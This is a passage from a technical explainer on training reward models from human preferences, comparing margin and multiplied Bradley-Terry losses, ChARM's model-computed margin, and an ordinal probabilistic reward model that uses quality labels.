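If every judge of a contested pair gives the same strength rating, multiplying the loss doesn't change the best reward gap, because it scales the votes on both sides equally, but adding a margin changes the gap a great deal. With a margin of 3, the best gap for a 12–8 split is 2.32 logits, which would correspond to a 91% majority without a margin. The margin therefore pushes the rewards of two responses far apart once one has a modest lead, even if people find them nearly equal.

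This may explain a pattern that Meta's researchers described in the appendix to the Llama 2 report. The margin pushed rewards towards the extremes and split them into two clusters, and larger margins strengthened this effect. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. Margins helped the reward model most on pairs with clearly different responses, but large margins could reduce its accuracy on similar pairs.

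Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and multiplied losses on the same data, and the multiplied loss gave the most accurate reward model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gaps between them were the right size.

*ChARM* replaces the annotator's rating with a margin that the model computes for itself. The reward model can also generate text, and the margin is

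M = L(rejected) − L(chosen),

where L is the language-modelling loss, which is high for text the model finds unlikely. If the model finds the chosen response much more likely than the rejected one, M is large and training demands a large gap. If it finds the rejected response more likely, M is negative and the label has little influence. At a reward gap of zero, the push towards the chosen response is 0.95 when M is 3 and 0.05 when M is −3.

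This protects the model against some wrong labels, but it also weakens the effect of correct labels that contradict the model's existing predictions. The formula also adds up the loss over all the words or word fragments in a response, so longer responses tend to have larger losses. If a rejected response has 100 extra fragments with an average loss of 1, those fragments add 100 logits to the margin. Averaging over the fragments would remove most of this effect. Unless the developer blocks the gradient through M, training can also lower the loss by making rejected responses more likely. A separate language-modelling term in the training objective should partly counteract this.

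Fang, Lin and colleagues report a 13% improvement for ChARM over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model at ranking role-play responses. It combines the margin with the extra training data and the language-modelling term, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the margin contributed.

A bounded scale can distinguish strong preferences without requiring ever larger rewards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability distribution over a finite set of ratings. Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. On a unanimous pair, this probability reaches 1 once every possible rating for the chosen response is higher than every possible rating for the rejected one, even if the gap is only one rating. The network's parameters may still grow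 without limit, but the average ratings stay within the scale.

An additional training step uses labels that describe each response as good, normal or bad, and steers the reward model's ratings towards the matching part of the scale. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 9 and each label covers three of them. Within these ranges, two good responses can differ by at most 2, while a good and a bad response differ by at least 4. This would handle the misspelt word well, because both copies would still count as good even if judges unanimously preferred the corrected one.

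The quality labels had a small effect on ranking accuracy. Across four model sizes, they raised the average on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. One of the paper's two overall averages excludes RewardBench because of known contamination, meaning that test examples may have leaked into training data.
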